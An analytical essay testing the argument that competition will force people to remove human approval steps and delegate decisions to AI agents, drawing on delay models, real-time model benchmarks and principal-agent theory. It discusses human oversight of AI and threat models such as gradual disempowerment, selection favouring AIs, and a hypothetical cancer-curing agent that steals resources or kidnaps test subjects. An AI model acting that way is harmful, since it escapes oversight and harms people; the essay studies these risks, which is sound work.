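# Delegating decisions to AI agents to keep pace with faster rivals: the argument and its weak points

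## The argument and where it came from

Writers on artificial intelligence often claim that competition will eventually force everyone to hand their decisions to software. They argue that anyone who waits for information to arrive, or for a person to approve each step, will lose to rivals whose software acts immediately. The claim comes up in discussions of stock trading, retail, computer security, AI research and war. It matters because most plans for keeping AI under control rely on a person who can reject its decisions, and if the claim is right, keeping such a person puts anyone who does so at a disadvantage.

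Suppose two online shops sell the same headphones, and a third shop cuts its price for them at 2:00 p.m. Both have software that detects the cut within a minute. At the first shop, the software calculates a new price and sends it to a manager, who is in a meeting and approves it two hours later. At the second shop, the software changes the price itself. New prices take five minutes to reach the comparison sites where customers look, so the second shop has matched the cut there by 2:06 and the first by 4:06. During the two hours in between, customers who compare prices have little reason to buy from the first shop.

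### Where the time goes

Each shop's owner is a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf someone or something makes a decision. A delegate is a person or program that makes decisions for a principal without asking first. Most delegates have been people. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents are not ready*, start with lawyers and real estate brokers, and argue that AI agents take delegation further than earlier digital services did because they accept a goal, make a plan and carry it out for the user. An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without approval of each step. The second shop's pricing program is a modest example. The first shop's program does the same arithmetic but has a human approval step, a point where the system must wait for a person to agree before it acts.

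Three delays separate an event from the response to it. The information lag is the time before the decision-maker learns of the event. The decision lag is the time the decision-maker then takes to choose a response, including any human approval. The action lag is the time the response needs to take effect. For the headphones, the information lag was one minute and the action lag was five minutes. Putting the program in charge cut the decision lag from two hours to almost nothing but didn't change the other two.

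The advantage is proportionally smaller when information arrives late. If both shops had learned of the price cut from a report that arrived eighteen hours later, the first would have responded after 20 hours and 5 minutes and the second after 18 hours and 5 minutes, about a tenth less time. A delegate can also shorten the information lag if it is closer to events than its principal, as a broker on a trading floor once was. But no delegate can react to what nobody has yet observed, and a program that orders stock does not shorten the delivery time.

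### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Delay costs something.
2. A delegate removes the delay.
3. Rivals will exploit whoever keeps it.
4. The loss from keeping the delay exceeds the risk of delegating.
5. Therefore all must delegate.

Any of the four premises can be false while the others are true, and the following sections test them in turn. The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. If premises 1 to 4 are true of a particular shop, they show only that the shop would do better to delegate. "Must" implies that a shop that keeps its manager in the loop will go out of business, or at least lose badly, but plenty of firms survive for decades with practices that slightly reduce their profits. "All" requires the premises to hold for every firm, including those whose customers do not compare prices by the minute.

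### Software that advises and software that acts

The argument took its present shape in replies to a proposal that would have kept the human approval step nearly everywhere. The proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky described both kinds of system as programs with two instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter given the available data. A tool then summarises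 the calculation for a user, whereas an agent executes the action. Because programmers can nearly always separate the two instructions, Karnofsky thought they could build very capable AI that only gave advice, and have most of the benefit with far less of the danger.

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He replied that such a programmer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This reply suits a lone reckless developer but fits the headphone shop rather badly, since nobody there is reckless and the manager who drops the approval step only wants to keep customers. Karnofsky also allowed that an AI might skip particular steps of human review of its data collection once it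 was clear that those steps worked as intended. Delegation could then grow step by step, and nothing in the proposal prevents competition from determining how fast.

Critics responded by pointing to software that already acted as an agent. In a discussion thread on the proposal, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter wrote that agency has "strong incentives due to real world advantages such as speed and capability" and listed self-driving cars, high-frequency trading algorithms, aircraft autopilots and guided missiles. Another observed that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, as the two-instruction sketch suggests, and that people already want programs that act, such as robots that clean the living room. Elsewhere in the debate, critics said that a program advising a human stock trader would lose to the automated traders already working in milliseconds. One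 reasonable reply was that human traders still existed, and if they could make money at all, those with a clever adviser would make more. Both sides had a point, because trading happens on several timescales, and a person who holds shares for months does not compete on speed with programs that hold them for a fraction of a second.

The same thread contains a cruder argument, that people will build agents because they build whatever they can conceive of, as they did the atomic bomb. Someone replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb. What people build depends on what they stand to gain from it. The argument from competition is better because it is based on a specific gain, keeping pace with faster rivals.

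### Speed and learning

The fullest case against advisory AI came four years later in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern makes two claims that later discussion has tended to merge. The first is that AI that acts will beat AI that advises, because people are slow. The second is that AI that acts will be more intelligent.

The claim about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As some steps of a process get faster, the steps left unchanged take up a growing share of the total time. If a person takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the latency of a trading algorithm, so *h* is one half and the firm can at most double its speed, which the essay calls "a crippling disadvantage". Removing the person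 multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − *h*), and this gain grows as the machine improves. If the software needs 60 minutes and the approval 10, dropping the approval cuts the total from 70 minutes to 60, making the process about 17 per cent faster. If better software needs only one minute, dropping the same approval cuts the total from 11 minutes to one. At some point, replacing the person may be worthwhile even if the AI is worse in many other respects.

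This argument supports premise 2 well but has little bearing on premise 3. An elevenfold gain in speed matters a great deal to a trading firm but not to someone who has until Friday to answer. Some of the essay's examples also involve problems other than delay. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 the humans' own mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games. Such mistakes do harm at any pace of play. The United States Air Force could not hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. More hiring would ease that shortage, but it would not help a trader who needs half a second to read a screen.

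The second claim is that a system that can act will often learn more from less, because it can choose which data to collect, which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. If researchers check a medical trial's results as they come in, for example, they can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. Gwern adds a proof that the essay calls trivial. An agent can always confine itself to giving advice, so agents include tools as a special case, and the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. The essay adds the condition that the agent needs enough data to learn when it should not act.

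Even if the claim about learning is right, it doesn't support the argument from delay, because it would also hold for a monopolist under no time pressure. Most of the actions it concerns take place inside the system or its training, so a shop could let its pricing program pick its own training examples and still require a manager's signature on every price. The proof also compares systems by how well they can perform a task. A principal has to consider what happens when the system performs the wrong task, in which case the option to act can make the outcome worse.

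Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they’re considerably worse", but does not say that everyone will delegate. Gwern grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop adoption, and maintains only that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there, which is easier to defend than the stronger claim that competition makes delegation necessary.

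### Tactics, strategy and a cure for cancer

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that competition creates pressure to delegate decisions to AI and tried to identify the limits of that pressure. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that advanced AI should take the form of many narrow services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or circuit design, with people directing the whole. Missile guidance and financial trading favour direct control by AI, and a party that refuses it there may lose. Drexler considered high-level strategy different because the stakes are higher, the urgency is lower and the criteria are often ambiguous. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can choose from a short list.

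Drexler's other reply is that slow deliberation and fast response are compatible. American nuclear strategy took shape over decades of planning and revision, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. This is possible because people choose a policy in advance, without time pressure, and a machine or a chain of command then applies it quickly. The manager of the headphone shop could likewise decide on Monday that the program may match any competitor's price down to a stated floor, and then attend meetings all week. The program would still act as a delegate, but within limits the manager had already set.

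Drexler distinguished three roles for people in the development of AI itself. People participate when they act inside the research process, where they may slow it down. They guide the research by setting its objectives and judging its results, and they monitor it by watching so that they can intervene. Guidance and monitoring need not cause delay. Drexler applied this distinction to basic research on AI methods and said that applications with direct effects on the world raise different concerns.

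The weak spot is the distinction between tactics and strategy. A long run of tactical choices, each made too quickly for anyone to review, can commit a firm or an army to a course that no one chose. Drexler thought that shocks surprising enough to require a superhumanly fast change of strategy would be rare, especially for decision-makers with excellent advice. That forecast may be right, but it doesn't settle how much a person decides when choosing from a list of options under time pressure.

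The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey tested the proposal on a single case. Other writers had worried that an AI told simply to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler would divide the work into many research tasks under human oversight. The law requires such oversight in medicine, and Drexler considers it part of the task. McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, estimated that these checks would delay a cure "maybe by hours, maybe by months" compared with an agent left to itself, and expected most people to accept that delay as reasonable for the sake of safety. McCluskey could think of no realistic example in which delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but found the cancer case "close enough to be unsettling". The difference would be smaller if the agent often stopped to ask for approval, because it would lose time too.

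The cancer case shows that premise 1 can hold when premise 3 does not. Delaying a cure for cancer by months would lead to a great many deaths, so premise 1 holds strongly. But the harm falls on patients, and the delay doesn't strengthen a rival unless another laboratory is close behind. An institution can therefore take its time over the checks and survive.

A reader of the review soon supplied the missing example, high-speed stock trading, in which software already acted far faster than people could supervise. The same reader feared that competition would push armed forces in particular towards unsafe systems, because military goals are harder to specify than the value of a portfolio and the incentive to get ahead is strong. In trading, the faster party often gains what the slower party loses, so premises 1 and 3 are both true there.

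The trading example is good evidence that competition removes approval steps, but much poorer evidence on McCluskey's slightly different question of whether competition favours systems with open-ended aims. Gwern calls a system an agent if it acts without waiting for approval, whereas Drexler and McCluskey see the danger in systems with broad goals that reach across many domains and far into the future. A trading program can act without approval and still have a very narrow job, and McCluskey later suggested safer designs for it along these lines in *Agenty AGI* (2022). McCluskey had said that if developers ever needed systems with open-ended aims in order to compete, this would be a "fire alarm", a clear sign that the risks were high.

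Another review of Drexler's report shows how quickly people move from "less effective" to "doomed". In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander imagined an AI service that proposes plans for making paperclips, which people review and use to become ten per cent more effective. The kind of agent the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about, which pursues its goal by any means available, would do better. That fact alone, Alexander wrote, "suggests there will be pressure to build the Bostromian agent eventually", and he admitted not understanding why Drexler disagreed. One answer is that this pressure has to be weighed against the risk of building the agent (premise 4), which is the main consideration when the agent might escape control.

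### From firms to whole economies

Later writers applied the argument to whole societies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and among armed forces acts on AI systems somewhat as natural selection acts on organisms, favouring those that take over human roles and gain influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, they argued, humans could gradually lose influence without any sudden seizure of power, and competition would put any company or country that held back at a disadvantage.

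These accounts include advantages in cost and quality as well as speed. They also change premise 4. In the shop example, a manager weighs the loss from delay against the risk of delegating and may decide to wait. Under selection, nobody has to judge that delegating is worth the risk. If firms that delegate take customers from firms that do not, delegation spreads even when managers misjudged the danger, as long as the harm comes late or falls on someone else. If a program's mistakes quickly ruin the firm that runs it, selection works against delegation.

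## What a delay costs a decision-maker

Premise 1 of the argument, that delay does some harm, is nearly always true, but the harm can be too small to matter. Its size depends on how much the situation changes between when the decision-maker last checks it and when the response takes effect.

### Out-of-date information

Suppose the owner of a headphone shop wants to match a particular competitor's price, which varies around an average of $100 and tends to drift back to it. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is a standard model of such a quantity. It has a mean, a variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean) and a rate *k* at which deviations fade. After a time *L*, a fraction e^(−kL) of a deviation remains on average, so 1/k is a rough measure of how long deviations last.

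Let *L* be the age of the owner's information when the new price takes effect. It is the sum of the information lag, the decision lag and the action lag. If the competitor's price was $10 above its mean at the last look, the best guess is that it is now 10e^(−kL) dollars above. Guesses of this sort are old deviations shrunk by e^(−kL), so they have a variance of s²e^(−2kL). The price itself has a variance of s². The difference comes from random changes since the last look, which no guess can capture, and it is the mean squared error of the best guess:

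s²(1 − e^(−2kL))

*Sampling for Remote Estimation of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2023) contains the same expression, averaged over random delays, for a receiver that tracks a distant quantity through a slow channel. The middle column below gives the formula's errors for a delay of one hour. The right-hand column gives the error if the owner copies the old price, which is 2s²(1 − e^(−kL)).

| How long deviations last (1/k) | Error of the best guess, as a share of s² | Error of copying the old value, as a share of s² |
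|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| One day | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| One hour | 86% | 126% |
| One minute | 100% | 200% |

The harm from an hour's delay varies widely between markets. An owner who ignored the competitor and always charged $100 would have an error of s². Copying an old price is therefore worse than ignoring it once the delay exceeds about 0.7/k.

The two shops from the earlier example show how much error an approval step can add. Suppose a typical deviation is $10 and deviations last about a day. The shop that waits two hours for its manager acts on information that is two hours and six minutes old, so its typical error is about $4. The shop whose program changes the price by itself acts on information six minutes old, so its typical error is about 90 cents. If deviations lasted a year, the errors would be about 22 cents and 5 cents, and few owners would care. If they lasted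 a minute, both shops would be wrong by about $10, and dropping the approval step would gain nothing because even six-minute-old information would be far out of date. With these delays, dropping the step reduces the squared error most when deviations last about 80 minutes.

The first moments of delay do the most damage, so a party that is almost up to date gains more from saving a minute than one that is hours behind. This helps explain why the fastest traders pay for tiny further gains in speed.

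The age of information is also an imperfect guide to its value. *Sampling and Remote Estimation for the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process through Queues* (2019) points out that age only partly reflects how far a quantity has moved, and that the sampling schedule that keeps information freshest does not give the smallest error. A shop manager might therefore do better with alerts about large price changes than with a report every ten minutes, even though the manager's figures would often be older.

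### An opponent who dodges

The competitor in this example sets prices without trying to confuse anyone. An opponent may instead be deliberately unpredictable, in which case the harm from a delay depends partly on what the opponent chooses to do.

Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the American military research institute RAND, studied this problem in the early 1950s. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, he imagined a battleship in mid-ocean and an enemy bomber flying too high for the ship to track. The plane has one bomb and perfect aim. The captain doesn't know when or where the pilot dropped the bomb until it explodes. Isaacs treated the time between the pilot's last sighting of the ship and the explosion as a single lag, whether it came from aiming or from the bomb's fall, just as *L* above combines three delays.

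Isaacs simplified the problem by putting the ship on a long row of points. At every tick it must move one point to the left or right, and the lag is a whole number of ticks. The pilot would always hit if there were no lag. With a lag of one tick, the ship can be at either of two points, and the captain chooses between them by tossing a coin, so the pilot hits half the time.

With a lag of two ticks, the ship can be at any of three points: where the pilot last saw it, or two steps to either side. If the captain could make all three equally likely, the pilot would hit only a third of the time. The captain can do this for one tick but not for every tick. Reaching an outer point takes two moves in the same direction, so the ship has to go straight on more often than it turns. Isaacs worked out that if the captain insists on equal chances again at the next tick, a ship that has just turned must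 always go straight on. A pilot who sees the turn then knows the next move, has only two points to choose between, and can hit at least half the time.

The captain therefore has to settle for a less even pattern that can continue indefinitely. Suppose the ship turns back at each tick with probability *x* and otherwise goes straight. Two ticks later, it is two points ahead with probability (1 − x)², back at the same point with probability x, and two points behind with probability x(1 − x). The last probability is always smaller than x, so the pilot will aim at one of the other two points. The captain does best by making those two equally likely. Solving x = (1 − x)² gives x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, which is also the pilot's chance of a hit.

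It was much harder to prove that no other pattern would protect the ship better. Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* credits Lester Dubins with the first proof, in 1953, and Isaacs and Samuel Karlin with an independent proof by a different method. Ferguson added explicit instructions for the pilot and extended the result to other maps. The same lag hurts the pilot more when the ship has more room to manoeuvre. On a honeycomb grid, where the ship has three possible moves at each tick instead of two, the pilot's chance drops to about 0.172.

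Longer lags are harder to analyse. *Near-optimal Finite Solutions to the Three and Four Step Discrete Evasion Games* (Goodson, 1983) collected the known limits and slightly improved one of them.

| Lag in ticks | Chance of a hit if the captain knew when the attack would come | Chance of a hit if the captain does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.25 | between 0.284 and 0.289 |
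| 4 | 0.2 | at most 0.237 |

The exact value for three ticks was still unknown when Goodson wrote. For two ticks, the captain needs to remember only the ship's last move, but mathematicians suspected that for three the best pattern might depend on the ship's whole history. Ferguson also listed as unsolved the versions in which the ship may stay still or moves on a square grid. Work on the problem continued for decades, and Morozov (2017), in *On solution of some multistage game with a lag*, proposed a method for a simpler version in which the pilot must attack by a set time.

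As with out-of-date prices, the first bit of delay does the most harm. The first tick halves the pilot's hits, the second lowers the hit rate by another 12 percentage points, and the third by 9 or 10. The delay matters only because the ship dodges. If the ship held a fixed course, the pilot could predict its position and hit it every time. The ship's defence requires no speed, because the captain never reacts to anything. The ship escapes more than three times in five by following a random pattern chosen in advance.

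Goodson notes that the pilot can always improve the odds by watching for a few more ticks before dropping the bomb, although a pilot who watches forever never drops it. The harmful delay is the one between the last look and the explosion, when the pilot's information is getting older. Waiting for more information before committing does harm only if the opportunity may disappear or a rival may take it. People who argue from competition tend to treat this kind of waiting and acting on old information as the same mistake.

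### Speed against quality

A decision-maker who takes longer also tends to decide better. A simple extension of the formula shows how to balance the two. Suppose that spending a time *L* on analysis leaves an error of q/L, so that twice the analysis halves the error, and suppose there are no other delays. While *L* is short, the error from out-of-date information is close to 2ks²L. The total is then about 2ks²L + q/L, which is smallest when

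L = √(q / 2ks²)

If one second of analysis leaves an error of 1 per cent of s², the best time to spend on analysis is about four seconds when deviations last an hour and 0.4 seconds when they last 36 seconds. So when the situation changes a hundred times faster, the decision should be only ten times faster. The rule q/L is an assumption chosen for simplicity, but whenever extra analysis helps, the best speed is rarely the highest available.

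In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off using language models from the Qwen2.5 family with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training. Larger models generally gave better answers but took longer. Storing a model's parameters less precisely made it faster but made its answers worse.

In a trading test, an agent started with $10,000 and traded Nvidia and Amazon shares using second-by-second prices from 5 August 2024. A program called the model whenever the gap between buying and selling prices grew wide enough to offer a profit, and a simulated exchange gave faster agents better prices. The best 14-billion-parameter version answered in 713 milliseconds and gained 26.5 per cent that day. A 7-billion-parameter version answered in 386 milliseconds but lost about 7 per cent.

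Speed helped when quality stayed roughly the same. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 17.2 per cent when it took 1,302 milliseconds and 23.1 per cent at 801 milliseconds, and did best at 713. Further compression cut the time to 623 milliseconds, but the gain fell to 12.9 per cent. At 558 milliseconds, the model's answers were useless and it earned nothing.

The other test was the fighting game *Street Fighter*, where a mediocre move at the right time often beats a good one that comes late. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered in 195 milliseconds achieved the highest rating. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered in 142 milliseconds but chose its moves badly. The game needs about 200 milliseconds to carry out each action, so answering faster than that brings no benefit.

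These results show that the trade-off exists, but the tests were too small to locate the best balance precisely. The trading test covered two shares on one day. In the game, each pair of models played 40 matches, so the difference between win rates of 72.5 and 80 per cent was three matches. Kang and colleagues also reported only the best setting of their own method for each model, which makes the method look better than it is.

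The trading profits are even less reliable as a guide to real markets. The researchers chose how steeply the price would worsen with delay, which determined how much speed was worth. They mention that other traders close such price gaps within milliseconds, so a model that took 713 milliseconds would usually arrive too late. They do not mention trading costs, a common omission in this field. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading systems based on language models by letting them place trades, mostly simulated ones, and only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

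### Language models against a running clock

The Qwen2.5 models are now old, but researchers have since tested much stronger ones. Several studies from October 2026 compare how models perform when their environment pauses while they decide and when it keeps changing.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of game, including Tetris and Snake, and scored their progress from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1-sol, a model that reasons before it answers, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, a "decision model" that chooses from a list of options without writing out its reasoning, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when the games paused for each response, but when they kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 and Jev averaged 13.5.

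A fast answer did not guarantee a high score, however. Pan and colleagues tested ten decision models that all answered in less than a second. The fastest took a quarter of a second and scored 7.4. The second slowest took 0.8 seconds and had the highest score, 16.6.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 20 games and 30 tasks on imitation websites, such as winning an auction or booking a cinema seat before it sold out. Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the clock stopped during its responses and 14 per cent when the clock kept running. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock stopped, but not always when it ran. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 42 to 58 per cent with the clock stopped but fell from 16 to 8 per cent with it running. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time in a board game with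 a ten-second limit per move because it spent 12.5 seconds checking and rechecking coordinates.

Even so, slowness explains only part of the failures. Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 2,326 failed attempts at tasks run in real time. The judge attributed 41 per cent to timing problems, including overlong reasoning, missed changes and acting or waiting at the wrong moment. Most of the rest came from incomplete attempts, mistakes in operating the interface and other errors. Jev answered in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8 per cent of tasks, compared with 36 per cent for the best model, GPT-6 Astra.

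An extra second or two improves some decisions more than others. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on a large set of questions with fixed answers, such as whether a message was attempted fraud. On tasks that did not involve acting as an agent, Jev answered in about a third of a second and was right 72.6 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 took 2.3 seconds and was right 81.1 per cent of the time, at about 200 times the cost. On forecasting questions, the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the best decision model was 13 percentage points, which matters to anyone who hopes to use the fast models for trading.

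The formula for out-of-date information shows roughly when the more accurate model is worth the extra two seconds. If deviations last an hour, a two-second delay adds an error of about 0.1 per cent of the variance, so the more accurate model is an easy choice, but if they last ten seconds, the same delay adds 33 per cent. Many decisions in business and government concern situations that change over hours or weeks. For these, replacing a careful model with a quick one saves money but barely improves timeliness.

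### Why the fastest contests favour simple programs

People are too slow to make the decisions that high-frequency trading and missile defence require, but general AI agents are often too slow as well.

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) shows this on a small scale with a shooting game. A commercial language-model agent took more than five seconds per decision and killed an average of 0.43 enemies per game. A much smaller language model that chose every action hit nothing. When the small model only picked a target, about once a second, and simple rules did the aiming and firing, every shot hit. The study attributes this skill to the rules, and the comparison was a side experiment, but the division of labour is sensible because aiming has to happen at once and is easy to reduce to rules, while the choice of target can wait a second.

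A slow model can also do its work before the contest starts. Pan and colleagues let GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections with the clock stopped, and write short instructions for Jev to follow. With those instructions, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, although GPT-6.1-sol took no part in the games. The instructions are a policy fixed in advance, but written by a machine. The method needs a setting where failed attempts do no harm and can be restarted from a saved position, which is possible in a game but not in a war. Where the method does work, there is no rush to write the instructions, so a person could read and approve them before the fast program used them.

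The systems that win the fastest contests, like the trading programs discussed earlier, tend to do narrow jobs, so their success is weak evidence of demand for general AI agents. The case for general agents is stronger where events move too fast for a person to approve each step but slowly enough for a model to work out a response, and where situations vary too much for anyone to write adequate rules beforehand.

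Tang and colleagues' comparison with people suggests that such cases exist. In the games, which depended most on quick reactions, people acted about every 0.9 seconds and succeeded 72 per cent of the time, while the best AI agent managed 32 per cent. On the web tasks, which resembled office work and involved detailed instructions and several steps, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and people 7 per cent. The 27 participants were new to the tasks and had to learn the rules while the clock ran, so practised staff would probably have done better. Faster models may overtake people in the games, but they would then also compete with simple programs.

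## Handing over a decision compared with waiting for approval

A delegate who acts immediately but badly can do more harm than a principal who acts late. The formula for out-of-date information gives the point at which the two harms are equal.

Suppose the owner of the headphone shop can either approve each price, which takes time, or leave pricing to a delegate that acts immediately and sometimes gets it wrong. Waiting gives a mean squared error of s²(1 − e^(−2kL)). Let the delegate's mean squared error be a share *d* of the variance s². This share covers everything that makes its prices wrong, including aims that differ from the owner's, ordinary mistakes and any short delay of its own. The delegate does better when *d* is smaller than 1 − e^(−2kL), which means when

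L > −ln(1 − d)/(2k)

If *d* is 0.2, the threshold is about 2.7 hours when deviations last a day and about 7 seconds when they last a minute.

| Delegate's error as a share of s² (d) | Threshold if deviations last a day | Threshold if deviations last a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 0.2 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 seconds |
| 0.5 | 8.3 hours | 21 seconds |
| 0.9 | 28 hours | 69 seconds |
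| 1 or more | never | never |

The last row follows because the error from waiting never exceeds s².

The manager in the earlier example acted on information two hours and six minutes old. If deviations last a day, the manager's error is 16 per cent of s², slightly lower than the error of a program with a *d* of 0.2 and higher than that of one with a *d* of 0.1. Both programs remove the delay, as premise 2 requires, but only the one with a *d* of 0.1 is worth using.

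Very different delegates can have the same *d*. Suppose a typical deviation is $10, so s² is 100. One program always aims $3 too high because its supplier earns a commission on sales, and it also makes random mistakes of about $3.30. Its mean squared error is 9 + 11 = 20, so its *d* is 0.2. Over a thousand products, the random mistakes mostly cancel but the bias doesn't. Another program prices perfectly except that it lists the headphones at zero once in 500 decisions. Its *d* is also about 0.2, but an owner with thin reserves has good reason to fear it more.

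### Asking a better-informed subordinate

Delay is only one reason a principal may know less than a delegate. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating to a better-informed subordinate with asking the subordinate for information and then deciding. Delegating is better for the principal as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

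This can be true even when asking takes no time. Suppose the right price is equally likely to be anything from $90 to $110. A salesperson knows the right price but always wants to charge $2 more. If the salesperson decides, the price is $2 too high and the squared error is 4.

If the owner asks for the figure instead, the salesperson has a reason to exaggerate, and the owner knows it. The salesperson can credibly convey only whether the right price is above or below $96. The owner then charges the middle of that range, $103 or $93. When the right price is exactly $96, the salesperson wants $98, which is $5 from either price, and so gains nothing by lying. The mean squared error is about 12, three times the error under delegation. An owner who asks nobody and always charges $100 has an error of about 33.

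Similarly, under the delay formula, a principal who waits longer becomes more uncertain and should therefore accept a more biased delegate.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A subordinate who expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever will pass, so the proposals reveal less of what the subordinate knows. Human approval steps are vetoes, so this finding counts against them. But it applies only if the subordinate adjusts proposals to suit the approver. A program that does fixed arithmetic won't do that, though one trained on which proposals managers accept might.

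Asking also does less harm when the answer is yes or no. In *Accept or Reject* (2014), Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen studied the decision to accept or reject a project of uncertain quality. If the principal has no information and the adviser's bias is small, taking advice works as well as delegating. For example, a shop owner does best to follow every recommendation from a slightly overkeen salesperson who can only answer "stock it" or "don't", so the shop stocks the same products as it would if the salesperson decided. In such cases, the main reason to delegate is to save the time spent asking.

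### One decision or every decision

The threshold applies to one kind of decision at a time. A program's *d* for headphone prices is a poor guide to its *d* for hiring staff. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this matters. It considers an agent's accuracy, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach", the options available to it.

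Delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Even if the principal and the agent share values, she must have what the paper calls total trust in it, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* herself. If their values may differ, she must come to agree with the agent's preference between any two acts once she learns its beliefs and values. The condition is this strict because "every possible decision" includes any choice on which they disagree, however slightly.

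For a single decision, a principal can weigh the agent's better information against its different aims. In one of the paper's examples, a box holds −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, and Alice must choose whether to open it. If she decides herself, she always opens it and gains $2 on average. Before choosing, Bob learns one amount that is not in the box. If he shared her values, his choices would gain her $2.33 on average. But Bob values each outcome at either $4 more or $3 less than she does, with equal probability, so his choices gain her only $1.92 on average. His information is worth 33 cents to her, but his different values cost her 42 cents, so she should keep the decision. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a wider margin, but their total omits two of Bob's correct choices.

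Reach, meaning the options an agent has access to, can instead favor delegating. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five. She gains about 67 cents on average, and he gains $1.90. A fast delegate similarly has more options than its principal when good offers expire before the principal can reply. Herrmann and colleagues add that wider reach can give an agent much worse options too.

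These results fit a firm that delegates its pricing and keeps control of hiring. It runs into trouble if a delegate that did well at one task faces problems nobody considered when granting it authority.

With a commercial AI system, the principal may also be unable to correct the delegate's aims. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 20 business scenarios with two options each, then changed the context to give legitimate reasons for switching. Park also compared a Meta model before and after alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Afterwards, the model was much less able to change its recommendation. The training also changed which groups the model favoured, such as customers or shareholders, rather than making it neutral. Some of this rigidity is deliberate and useful for safety, but it means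 the buyer cannot always reduce the part of *d* due to wrong aims by writing better instructions.

### Envoys, captains and the telegraph

For centuries, governments faced the same choice with their envoys. A letter took a month or more to cross the Atlantic, so an envoy who asked for instructions might wait months for an answer. Envoys often had to decide before instructions arrived, and some in effect made policy.

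Naval captains on distant stations had similar freedom. The British Admiralty gave them written orders, rewarded them with a share of the value of captured ships, and held courts martial afterwards. In 1757 the navy shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost to relieve the garrison on Minorca. The rewards could improve a captain's aims but also distort them, since a rich merchant ship paid better than a dangerous warship.

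Delegates at a distance sometimes pursued their own aims. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson, in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, found that people far from the capital began nearly a quarter of important cases of great-power expansion without authorisation. Between 1864 and 1866, for example, a local Russian officer exceeded his orders by taking the city of Chimkent and then disregarded them by taking Tashkent, and Russia kept both cities.

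Anderson's *Patterns of Inadvertent Expansion, 1816–2014* reports that unauthorised expansion was significantly more likely where the territory had no telegraph connection. This fits the idea that slow communication weakens control, though places without a telegraph were often also remote and badly defended. The data also do not show how often the discretion of envoys and officers served their governments well, so they cannot settle whether those governments delegated too much.

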